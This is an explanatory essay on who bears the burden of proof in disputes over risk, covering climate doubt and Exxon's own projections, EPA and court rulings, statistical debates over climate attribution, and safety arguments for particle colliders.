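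The method works when products are left unregulated by default, because a product's defenders then only have to keep the argument going. Oreskes and Conway think most of these physicists acted more from a belief in free markets than for money, so industry payments are a poor test of who was sincere.

| What critics had to prove | An example of the demand | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is warming | In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, questioned whether it was | Hansen had reported about 0.4°C of warming nine years earlier |
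| People are the cause | In 2000 ExxonMobil wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming | The IPCC had reported a discernible human influence in 1995 |
| The effects will be serious | In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said models could not show how 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from 450 | A 1982 Exxon projection implied a difference of 1.3°C |
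| Action is worth the cost | In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto because it would harm the economy and exempted China and India | Economists disagreed, many of them honestly |

Opponents added new demands more often than they dropped old ones, so the demands overlapped more than the table suggests. Tillerson was still questioning the cause in 2013, and Bush mentioned gaps in the science as well as the cost.

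Each demand is reasonable on its own, since a policy to cut emissions makes sense only if all four claims are true. The problem is applying a scientist's standard of proof to each one. If each claim is 90% likely and independent of the others, someone who insists on 95% can reject the policy at every stage. Yet the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is far above the threshold for many precautions.

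Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* reports that Molina made a related complaint at a 2011 meeting. He said critics treated climate science as a house of cards that one error would bring down. He compared it instead to a jigsaw puzzle, where people can recognise the picture even with dozens of pieces missing.

### What Exxon's own scientists had projected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how much the company had known about global warming. They collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists, and found 16 projections of future temperature dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of them and took the other four from outside work.

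| Measure | Exxon and ExxonMobil | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projections | 16 | 18 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C (±0.04) | 0.19°C (±0.03) |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

A skill score of 100% means a projection perfectly matched later temperatures, and zero means it did no better than assuming no change. Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, and 12 were after adjusting for how much carbon dioxide and other gases people actually released. The oldest projection, from 1977, was the worst and predicted too much warming. The projections that Hansen showed the Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

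Company scientists had also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC reported a detection in 1995. An internal memo from 1988 had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying publicly that scientific uncertainty limited any objective judgement of the human role.

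Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but most of the documents are public, so anyone can check the figures against them. The evidence shows that Exxon knew about as much as academic scientists did and told the public that much less was known. That is a serious charge even if Exxon knew no more than everyone else. The accuracy of the forecasts does not show that Exxon's scientists were certain of them, because nobody in 1982 could have known how well they would turn out. The scientists also published some of these projections in journals, so the company did not keep all its research secret.

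### Honest disagreement about cost

People who accept the climate science can still disagree about how fast to cut emissions. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern recommended strong, immediate cuts. He estimated that they would cost about 1% of the world's output a year, while failing to act would cause damage equivalent to losing at least 5% a year. Nordhaus also accepted the science but recommended a modest carbon tax that would rise over time.

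Much of the gap came from the discount rates the two men applied to future damage. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people because they will live later, so his assumptions implied a rate of about 1.4%. Nordhaus used about 5.5%, close to what investors earn on capital. Measurements of the atmosphere cannot show which rate is right, yet damage of $1 trillion in 100 years counts as about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and about $5 billion at Nordhaus's.

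Countries also disagreed honestly about fairness. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound industrial countries without new commitments from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Developing countries answered that the industrial countries had released most of the gas and were richer. Both arguments are about who should pay, so a senator could cast that vote without doubting Charney's estimate.

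An outsider can often tell this kind of disagreement from manufactured doubt. Stern and Nordhaus published their assumptions, so readers can change a number and see how the results change. Someone who manufactures doubt tends to say different things in private and in public, as Exxon did. Another warning sign is a double standard, such as rejecting climate models as too uncertain while relying on equally uncertain models of what a carbon tax would do to the economy.

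### Does telling people about the consensus help?

Doubt had spread partly through claims that scientists disagreed, so some researchers tried telling people how much scientists agree. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested such a message on 1,104 Americans. They argued that a correct view of the consensus is a "gateway" to other beliefs, and through them to support for action. Conversely, according to *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, experiments have found that sceptical articles, and news reports that give sceptics disproportionate space, lower people's estimates of how much scientists agree.

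*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international test. It recruited 10,527 people online and divided them into three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second read this and also that 88% agree it is a crisis. The third read a control message. Before reading the messages, participants underestimated the 97% figure by about 12 points on average.

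| Outcome of the 97% message | Effect size (*d*) | Share of the control group that the average reader of the message would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry about it | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect size is the gap between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve, and an effect of zero would give 50% there. People learned the fact, became very slightly more convinced, and hardly changed their minds about policy. The results on support for public action were about 1.6 times as probable if the message had no effect as if it had one, which is almost no evidence either way. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to people's support or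 worry.

The message did not backfire among right-leaning people or those who distrusted climate scientists. They changed their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. But the volunteers were not typical of their countries, since 68% had a university degree, and they read the message only once, while campaigns can repeat theirs for years. A single sentence about scientists takes little effort and seems worth saying, but it probably won't win support for a carbon tax.

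### The burden of proof in American law

In 1977 the US Congress allowed the EPA to act on predicted harm from pollution, including pollution from new vehicles. In 1999 campaigners asked the agency to limit greenhouse gases from cars. It refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the authority and that the science was too uncertain.

Massachusetts and others sued, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The majority held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the EPA could not refuse to regulate them merely because some doubt remained. The agency could rely on uncertainty only if it was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgement about whether the gases contribute to warming, and the agency had to say so. The Court left the scientific question for the EPA to decide.

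In 2009 the EPA decided that six greenhouse gases endanger the health and welfare of present and future generations. This decision, known as the endangerment finding, became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. Industry groups and several states challenged it, and in 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, relying partly on its own *Ethyl* ruling about leaded petrol.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas limit for vehicles. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes the agency's reasons as mainly legal. The EPA now argued that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards to deal with global climate change. It cited two recent Supreme Court rulings. One requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress for regulations of great economic and political importance, and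 the other ended courts' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

This approach avoids the burden of proof on the science, because the EPA does not have to show that the 2009 evidence was wrong if the law does not cover global warming. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, notes that the agency did not centre its case on disputing that evidence. It also argued that limits on American vehicles would be "futile" because they would barely affect the climate. If every country reasoned this way about its own vehicles, none would limit them. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 2007, when the majority observed that governments rarely solve a large problem in a single step.

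Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, and 24 states joined with cities and counties in another suit a month later. The case has moved slowly:

- On 22 April the appeals court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments, according to Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, a lawyer's blog post that supports the repeal. One motion asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues.
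- On 29 July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their complaint that the EPA had replaced its futility analysis in the final rule, using data and methods that it had not previously disclosed.
- By 15 August the court had neither ruled on the outstanding procedural motions nor set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog sceptical of climate science.

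Menton accuses the challengers of stalling in the hope of a friendlier president in 2029. But the repeal stays in force during any delay unless the judges suspend it, which favours the EPA in the meantime. Nilsen reports that lawyers expect the case to take years and perhaps reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still serves. If the court accepts the EPA's reading of the law, only Congress could restore the agency's power, however strong the evidence of harm became.

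### What the International Court of Justice said

In 1995 the International Court of Justice avoided deciding who bore the burden of proof over French nuclear tests. It came closer to the question in July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu.

The judges treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. They held that states must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that a lack of full certainty does not excuse them from acting. A state may breach that duty by ignoring plausible signs of danger, even if no one has yet proved the harm.

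This lowers the standard of proof for precautions but does not reverse the burden. A state that wants compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful act and the damage it suffered. The judges thought this would be harder to show than for local pollution, but not impossible. The advisory opinion is not binding, but national courts can use it when they interpret their own law.

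### Why ozone was easier

| | CFCs | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Who releases them | Users of a few kinds of product, made by about 15 companies | Almost everyone, through fuel, farming and forest clearance |
| Substitutes | Available for most spray cans in the 1970s, and within reach for other uses by the late 1980s | Expensive or missing for most uses in the 1990s; now cheap for much electricity and many vehicles |
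| Cost to the main producers | At most 2% of DuPont's business | Most of the business of an oil company |
| Visibility | A sudden loss over Antarctica, with a risk of skin cancer that people understood | Gradual changes within large natural swings |

Watson, Solomon and Molina discussed this comparison at the 2011 meeting, and Science News reports that they did not think the ozone treaty could serve as a model. Molina said scientists had been lucky that "something really big happened" over Antarctica. Solomon pointed out that ozone loss threatened people in their own lifetimes, whereas those who will suffer most from warming have often contributed little to it or are not yet born. The scientists at the meeting thought the number of people responsible was perhaps the biggest obstacle.

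The number of sources also affects how well a precaution works. The United States could cut a large part of the world's CFC releases by banning one type of product. A country that taxes carbon pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so its government may prefer to wait for others to act even when it has no doubts about the science.

Two of the differences have shrunk since 2011. According to the IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions, the cost of solar power and of lithium-ion batteries fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019, so precautions that were once expensive now have a much lower action threshold. Warming has also become easier to see, and 2024 was the hottest year on record at the time. Cheaper substitutes have probably done more for policy than visible warming has, since a government can install cheap solar panels without settling any argument about the climate.

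## Should natural variability remain the default when scientists attribute climate effects?

By 2007 the IPCC thought it very likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. Researchers usually tested for particular effects one at a time, such as whether warming had increased one region's rainfall or made a certain heatwave more likely. Each time, they started by assuming that people had no influence.

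### How a careful test can miss most real effects

Researchers usually work in two steps. In the first, called detection, they show that a trend or event is too unusual for natural variation to explain easily. In the second, called attribution, they use a climate model to separate the human contribution from the natural one.

Detection usually relies on a p-value. *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”* (2026) quotes a definition of this value: the chance of getting an effect at least as impressive as the one seen, assuming the effect is a fluke. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis only if this chance is below 5%. When there is no real effect, they therefore raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

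The convention doesn't limit how often scientists miss a real effect. That depends on the power of the test, which is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size.

Suppose warming has raised a region's average yearly rainfall by 0.25 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much rainfall normally varies from year to year. Researchers know the old average and have 20 years of new measurements. To keep false alarms at 5%, they can announce an increase only if the average of those measurements exceeds the old average by 1.645/√20, or about 0.37 standard deviations. The real increase is smaller than that, so they have only about a 30% chance of detecting it, which requires those 20 years to be enough wetter than the new climate's average to cross that threshold.

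| Years of measurements | Chance of detecting the increase | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 70% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% |
| 80 | 72% | 28% |
| 160 | 94% | 6% |

If 100 regions all had this increase, 20-year studies would detect it in about 30 and miss it in about 70. In 100 regions with no change, the same studies would produce about five false alarms. If researchers accepted a 20% false-alarm rate, they would detect the increase 61% of the time.

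*Diary For Statistical War Correspondents on the Latest Ban on Speech* (2019) calls it an age-old fallacy to treat a non-significant result as evidence for the null hypothesis. If a study has 30% power, someone who thought an increase was 50% likely beforehand should still think it about 42% likely after a non-significant result.

### Trenberth, Allen and Curry

Kevin Trenberth, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, proposed reversing the null hypothesis in a 2011 speech to American meteorologists. Judith Curry, a climate scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recounts in *Null hypothesis discussion thread* (2011) that the editor of *WIREs Climate Change* then invited Trenberth to argue for the idea and her to argue against it. Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, replied to both.

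In *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, Trenberth (2011) accepted that "no human influence" was a suitable null hypothesis before the IPCC's 2007 report. Because that report called warming "unequivocal" and very likely caused by people, he thought the burden of proof should shift to anyone claiming that people had no influence.

He illustrated the problem with a place where the temperature averages 10°C, with a standard deviation of 5.6°C. If the climate warms by one standard deviation, any single reading below about 21°C would still count as natural under a conventional test. Only about 17% of readings in the new climate would exceed that. But the average of a dozen independent readings would reveal a shift this large about 93% of the time, so the problem is worst for single events, short records and small changes.

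Trenberth admitted that the reversed null hypothesis is "trickier", because researchers have to assume something specific, such as a 5% increase in rainfall, and then try to disprove it. Rainfall varies so much that they often can't rule out either a 5% increase or no increase. Reversing the default then only changes which of these unproven claims they report.

*In defense of the traditional null hypothesis* (Allen, 2011) objected that human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, and that scientists need to find out which are which. Allen wanted them to assume that people had not made an event more likely unless the evidence suggested otherwise. Reversing the null hypothesis could lead people to blame warming for a cold spell that warming had made less likely.

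Trenberth and Allen were partly defending different claims. Trenberth argued that all storms now form in warmer, moister air, so human activity affects every one of them. That can be true even if human activity made a particular storm less likely. Allen has the better argument about single events, because evidence that people have warmed the planet does not show whether they made a particular flood more or less likely. But Trenberth fairly complained that people who use the traditional test often read "no significant increase in rainfall" as "no increase", when the record was too short to detect one.

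In *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis* (2011), Curry argued against reversing the null hypothesis, but she did not defend the traditional one either. She explained her reasoning on her blog (Curry, 2011) using the IPCC's claim that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. Almost everyone agrees that "no human influence" is false, so rejecting it would not show that people had caused *most* of the warming. A more logical null hypothesis would be that greenhouse gases had caused less than half, but this would separate a contribution of 49% from one of 51%, a difference that hardly matters. She wanted scientists to debate how large the human contribution was compared with natural variability.

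Allen replied that "most" simply means more than half, a share he considered large enough to matter for policy and small enough for scientists to reject "not most" with useful confidence. The IPCC's 2013 report used this kind of test, explaining that "very likely greater than half" meant scientists could reject "less than half" at the 10% level (quoted in Mann, Lloyd and Oreskes, 2017, *Assessing climate change impacts on extreme weather events*). The IPCC also based its conclusion on patterns of change in the oceans and at different heights in the atmosphere, as RealClimate (2012) pointed out.

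Curry's complaint about 49% and 51% applies to any cutoff, including the 5% rule. Scientists can avoid this problem by publishing an estimate with a range, such as 60 to 90% of the warming, so readers can see how far the estimate is from half. Allen also accused Curry of wanting to abandon hypothesis tests. She answered that she objected only to null hypothesis tests in attribution, and that scientists can test a hypothesis in other ways.

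### The Bayesian alternative

A climate blog post, *null hypothesis in climate science* (2011), argued that conventional statistics cannot answer the questions people ask, such as how probable a human effect is given the data. It described Trenberth as trying to reach a Bayesian approach but not quite succeeding.

Mann and colleagues set out such an approach six years later. They start with what physics already suggests and update it as data arrive. In one of their examples, scientists are 90% confident that extra warmth and moisture favour an increase in some type of extreme event, but think changes in air movement are equally likely to favour or oppose it. Mann and colleagues put the overall chance of an increase at 70%.

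They don't show the steps, but assuming that the two factors are equally strong on average gives their figure of 70%. The chance that both factors favour an increase is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the chance that both oppose it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. They conflict in the remaining 50% of cases, and half of those end in an increase, which adds 25 points to the 45%. The answer falls towards 50% if air movement usually has the stronger effect, and rises towards 90% if it usually has the weaker one.

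Suppose researchers then run the 20-year rainfall test from the earlier example. Bayes' theorem gives these results:

| Chance of an increase before the test | After a non-significant result | After a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 93% |
| 50% | 42% | 86% |
| 10% | 8% | 40% |

Mann and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a simulation of 100 sites over 64 years. Each year, each site had either more or fewer extreme events than average. The chance of having more was 50% in an unchanged climate and 60% or 75% in the changed climates. The conventional method kept predicting 50% at a site until a test rejected that figure at the 5% level. The Bayesian method revised its prediction whenever new data arrived.

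The Bayesian method started as if researchers had already seen four years, two of them active. If 10 of the first 16 real years were active, it would estimate the chance of an active year as (10 + 2)/(16 + 4), or 60%. The conventional method would still predict 50%, because if that were the true chance, at least 10 of 16 years would be active about 23% of the time.

When the true chance was 60%, the conventional test had rejected a 50% chance at only about half of the sites after 64 years. The Bayesian estimates reached the right answer much sooner. They were also about as accurate as the conventional ones when the climate had not changed, so the faster detection did not cause many more mistakes.

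However, the simulation compares the Bayesian method with an unusually rigid version of conventional statistics. A conventional statistician who saw 10 active years out of 16 could estimate the chance of an active year as 62.5%, with a wide margin of error, without waiting for a significant result. Stott, Karoly and Zwiers (2017) argued more generally, in *Is the choice of statistical paradigm critical in extreme event attribution studies?*, that attribution mainly involves estimating probabilities, which researchers can do with either kind of statistics.

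They also warned that knowledge about the whole planet can mislead people about one region. A warmer atmosphere brings heavier extreme rain globally, but climate change has reduced winter rainfall in south-west Australia. Frost risk has unexpectedly increased in parts of southern Australia. Someone who began with a strong belief in heavier rain everywhere could misread a short local record.

Mann and colleagues also gave an ethical reason for their approach. They argued that conventional practice puts the reputation of climate science ahead of people's safety, whereas drug regulators assume a drug is harmful until its maker shows it is safe. Stott and colleagues replied that which mistake is worse depends on who uses the result. A town that overestimates its future floods may spend scarce money on defences it does not need. The ethical argument also risks counting the same caution twice,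 so accuracy is a better reason to use Bayesian methods.

### Taking the weather pattern as given

Attribution researchers often compare the probability of an event in today's climate, *P*₁, with its probability in a simulated world without human influence, *P*₀. The ratio *P*₁/*P*₀ shows how much more likely the event has become. The fraction of the risk that people are responsible for is 1 − *P*₀/*P*₁, so if people have doubled the probability, they are responsible for half the risk.

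A small shift in the average can multiply the probability of an extreme. In another of Trenberth's examples, raising the average temperature from 10 to 12.8°C increases the chance of a reading above 25°C from about 0.4% to 1.5%, so the shift accounts for about three quarters of the new risk. In 2004, the first study of this kind concluded that human influence had very likely more than doubled the probability of temperatures like those in Europe's hot summer of 2003.

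The "storyline" method takes the weather pattern as given and asks how warming changed its effects. People have likened it to an autopsy, according to a 2025 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. For example, researchers might take a snowstorm's winds as given and calculate how much more snow fell because the air was warmer and moister. Air can hold up to about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. Trenberth cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, produced 6 to 8% more rain because of human influence.

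The two methods can give very different impressions of the same event. One study found that global warming had made the 2010 Russian heatwave much more likely, while another found that its intensity was mainly natural. Both can be right, because one degree of warming may be a small part of a heatwave eight degrees above normal and still make a record much more likely.

Supporters of the storyline method point out that it doesn't require a model to predict how warming changes winds and storm tracks, which models often do badly. But it then leaves out any change in how often the weather pattern occurs. The overall change in risk is roughly:

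change in how often the pattern occurs × change in the chance of the event when it does

Suppose warming doubles the chance that a certain type of storm will cause a flood, and a storyline study finds this doubling. If warming also makes such storms half as common, the region's flood risk hasn't changed, and anyone who treats the doubling as the overall change will overstate human influence. If warming makes the storms twice as common, the flood risk has quadrupled, and they will understate it. Otto (2017) notes in *Attribution of weather and climate events* that changes in circulation can strengthen or counteract the direct effects of a warmer atmosphere.

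Stott and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum according to how much researchers hold fixed. At one end, researchers fix only natural influences such as volcanoes and the sun. They can also fix the observed sea temperatures, and at the other end, in the storyline approach, they fix most of the storm itself. An engineer sizing a storm drain may find the storyline answer more useful, but an insurer needs to know how often the storms will occur.

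### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to make cautious forecasts, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of forecasts with outcomes and interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

| Forecast or warning | What happened | Direction of the error |
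|---|---|---|
| First IPCC report (1990): warming and sea level | Both rose less than its main forecasts | Overstated |
| 2001 IPCC report: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | It rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Understated |
| 2001 IPCC report: warming | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | About right |
| Climate models in the 2007 IPCC report: summer sea ice in the Arctic | It shrank much faster than in any of the models | Understated |
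| NASA (1992): an Arctic ozone hole could form that spring | A mild end to the winter prevented it | A warning that did not come true |

Critics of the theory can point to the first and last rows. The 1992 case is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because NASA said only that a hole *could* form, and a comparable one did form over the Arctic in 2011. Brysse and colleagues think the reaction to the warning helps explain the later caution. Newspaper columnists accused NASA's scientists of crying wolf, and the agency said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

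Their interviews give the theory some direct support. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suspected that IPCC authors' best guesses were often worse than the figures they published. Neil Harris, another ozone researcher, thought each IPCC report had put too little emphasis on the more extreme possibilities.

The 2007 IPCC report shows how this can happen. Scientists had recently observed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC didn't trust the models, so it left out future changes in the speed of ice flow and projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It mentioned the omission, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres as the upper limit. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated rises of up to two metres.

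Mann and colleagues blame such understatement partly on the "no effect" null hypothesis. That explanation is plausible for extreme weather, but not for the ice sheet figures, which were too low because they left out a process nobody could model well. Publishing a rough separate estimate of that process, labelled as unreliable, would have helped more than reversing the null hypothesis, which would not have fixed the omission.

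The evidence for a general habit is suggestive but thin. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge covering only a small part of all climate forecasts, and several of the comparisons used much of the same data. Political attacks, faulty models and the need for agreement could each produce low forecasts, so a low forecast doesn't show that scientists were afraid of drama. Adding something to every forecast to correct for the habit would also be a mistake, since some past forecasts were accurate and others were too high.

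### What scientists do now

In July 2026 a committee of 14 experts updated the National Academies' 2016 review of extreme event attribution. According to the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), researchers combine observations, climate models and statistics to compare an event's likelihood and intensity with what they would be in a simulated world without human emissions. The committee wants more studies that apply several approaches to the same event. VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* adds that this kind of cross-checking has already become more common, and that some organisations now produce results within days.

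Current practice is therefore closest to what Stott and colleagues recommended. Researchers still compare events with a world without human influence, but they mostly estimate how much people have changed an event instead of only testing whether they did. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that attention is turning to how severe the damage will be as extreme events increasingly overlap.

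The committee did not assume human influence where the evidence was weak. It had the most confidence in studies of extreme heat and cold, followed by large-scale heavy rain, and the least in studies of thunderstorms and tornadoes. Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* reports that confidence also remains low for individual hurricanes and wildfires.

Two critics accused the committee of opposite faults. Roger Pielke Jr., of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, had called the project "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation" on the day of its first meeting. Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, praised most of the report but thought it had again erred on the side of least drama. He cited a 2025 study he co-wrote, which found that large summer waves in the jet stream get stuck, prolonging heatwaves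 or rain, about three times as often as they did half a century ago. Mann considered it misleading for the committee to write that scientists had "not yet definitively linked" such changes to human-caused warming.

The committee's wording seems fair. In the passages Mann quotes, the study says the increase "aligns with" conditions that warming favours, which is weaker than claiming a definite link. But Mann also says that current climate models reproduce these episodes poorly. If so, a study that relies on those models should report any effect they miss as unknown rather than count it as natural.

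Scientists can leave such a question open, but a court must rule for one side. Eos describes a lawsuit against ExxonMobil and other companies over a death in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which killed more than 1,400 people. Scientists have said the heatwave would have been nearly impossible without global warming. The plaintiff can therefore rely on some of the field's best evidence, though she must still connect the companies to the harm. Someone who lost a home to a tornado would have a much harder case, because the evidence linking tornadoes to warming is weaker and the plaintiff in a civil trial bears the burden of proof.

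## How can a warning be assessed when the decisive test could be the disaster?

Climate researchers can check their methods against past heatwaves and storms. Nobody could learn that way from a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth, a nuclear war that darkened the sky, or a microbe that immune systems could not fight. People have had to judge these dangers on indirect evidence, and have placed the burden of proof differently each time.

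| | Particle colliders | Nuclear winter | Mirror organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | Laboratories offered proof of safety to the public, but in court opponents had to show a danger | Those who warned had to show that a war would cool the planet | Under a 2024 proposal, anyone who wants to create one must first show that it would be safe |
| Indirect evidence | Cosmic rays and the survival of old stars | Climate models, wildfires and burning oil wells | Experiments with mirror-image molecules |
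| Before whom | Panels of physicists, then judges | The public, politicians and military planners | Other scientists, funders and governments |

### What people feared from colliders

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, journalists began asking whether it could destroy the planet. People later asked the same about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN switched on near Geneva in 2008.

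The main worry at Brookhaven was about strangelets. Protons and neutrons contain two kinds of quark, and a strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists what would have to be true for one to destroy the Earth:

1. Strange matter can be stable.
2. Some strangelets with a negative charge are stable enough to last. A positive one would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive.
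3. The collider can make them.
4. One of them survives the collisions that slow it down.
5. It then absorbs nuclei and grows until it has consumed the planet.

Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three claims convincing. If those three were nevertheless true, the other two would be plausible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes one description in which the whole Earth ends up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

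*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the reasons for dismissing worries about black holes at the LHC kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two groups of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. In its 2003 safety report, CERN answered that these tiny black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but have never observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, which produced an argument meant to hold even if the black holes never evaporated.

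### What old stars can tell us

Some cosmic rays, which are particles from space, hit the atmosphere with far more energy than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can produce. KIT, a German technical university, estimates that over several billion years cosmic rays have caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million LHC experiments would. The Earth has survived them, so such collisions seem to be harmless.

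The Earth's survival under cosmic rays might show only that fast black holes are harmless. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is nearly at rest, so anything the collision makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light and may pass straight through the planet. But two beams that meet head-on can leave something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close the gap in the cosmic-ray argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. An electrically charged black hole would lose energy to the matter around it and stop inside the Earth even if it started fast, so the original argument works for charged black holes. For neutral ones, they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. White dwarfs of the right mass are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. If stable black holes could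 destroy the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars too.

How quickly a black hole grows depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers see many that are over a billion years old. In the most extreme scenario, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would have lasted only a few thousand years. The two arguments overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so together they cover every possible distance.

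Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". For them to have missed a real danger, extra dimensions would have to exist, black holes would have to fail to evaporate yet still lose their charge through a process that depends on much the same physics, and the astronomy would have to be wrong.

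The analysis covered black holes only up to the LHC's energy. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to reassess the production rates, the trapping of black holes inside the Earth and the evidence from stars.

### How small a risk did the laboratories have to show?

Before RHIC started, two groups of physicists calculated upper limits on the chance of a strangelet disaster. The group that Brookhaven consulted used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for 4.5 billion years. The other, at CERN, used the rate at which stars explode. Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population of about 6 billion.

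| Limit for ten years of RHIC | Highest probability of disaster | Expected deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven, more cautious | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN, if the Earth is destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| CERN, if it takes up to a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

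These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and all the evidence is consistent with a risk of zero. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. He doubts that the US government would have approved a machine certain to kill 120 people.

The physicists had described their results in much more reassuring terms. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven group said that limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the chance of disaster left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk per run were at the group's own limit of 1 in 50 million, the chance of at least one disaster in that time would be about 63%.

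The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a high risk but weak evidence against a small one, and Kent suspects that the Brookhaven group misjudged this. Suppose ten years of running RHIC carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster. On the most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would then have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime, so the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving.

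After Kent objected, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring remarks and wrote that it had not tried to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again. The laboratory had accepted a burden of proof, but nobody had decided in advance what proof would be sufficient.

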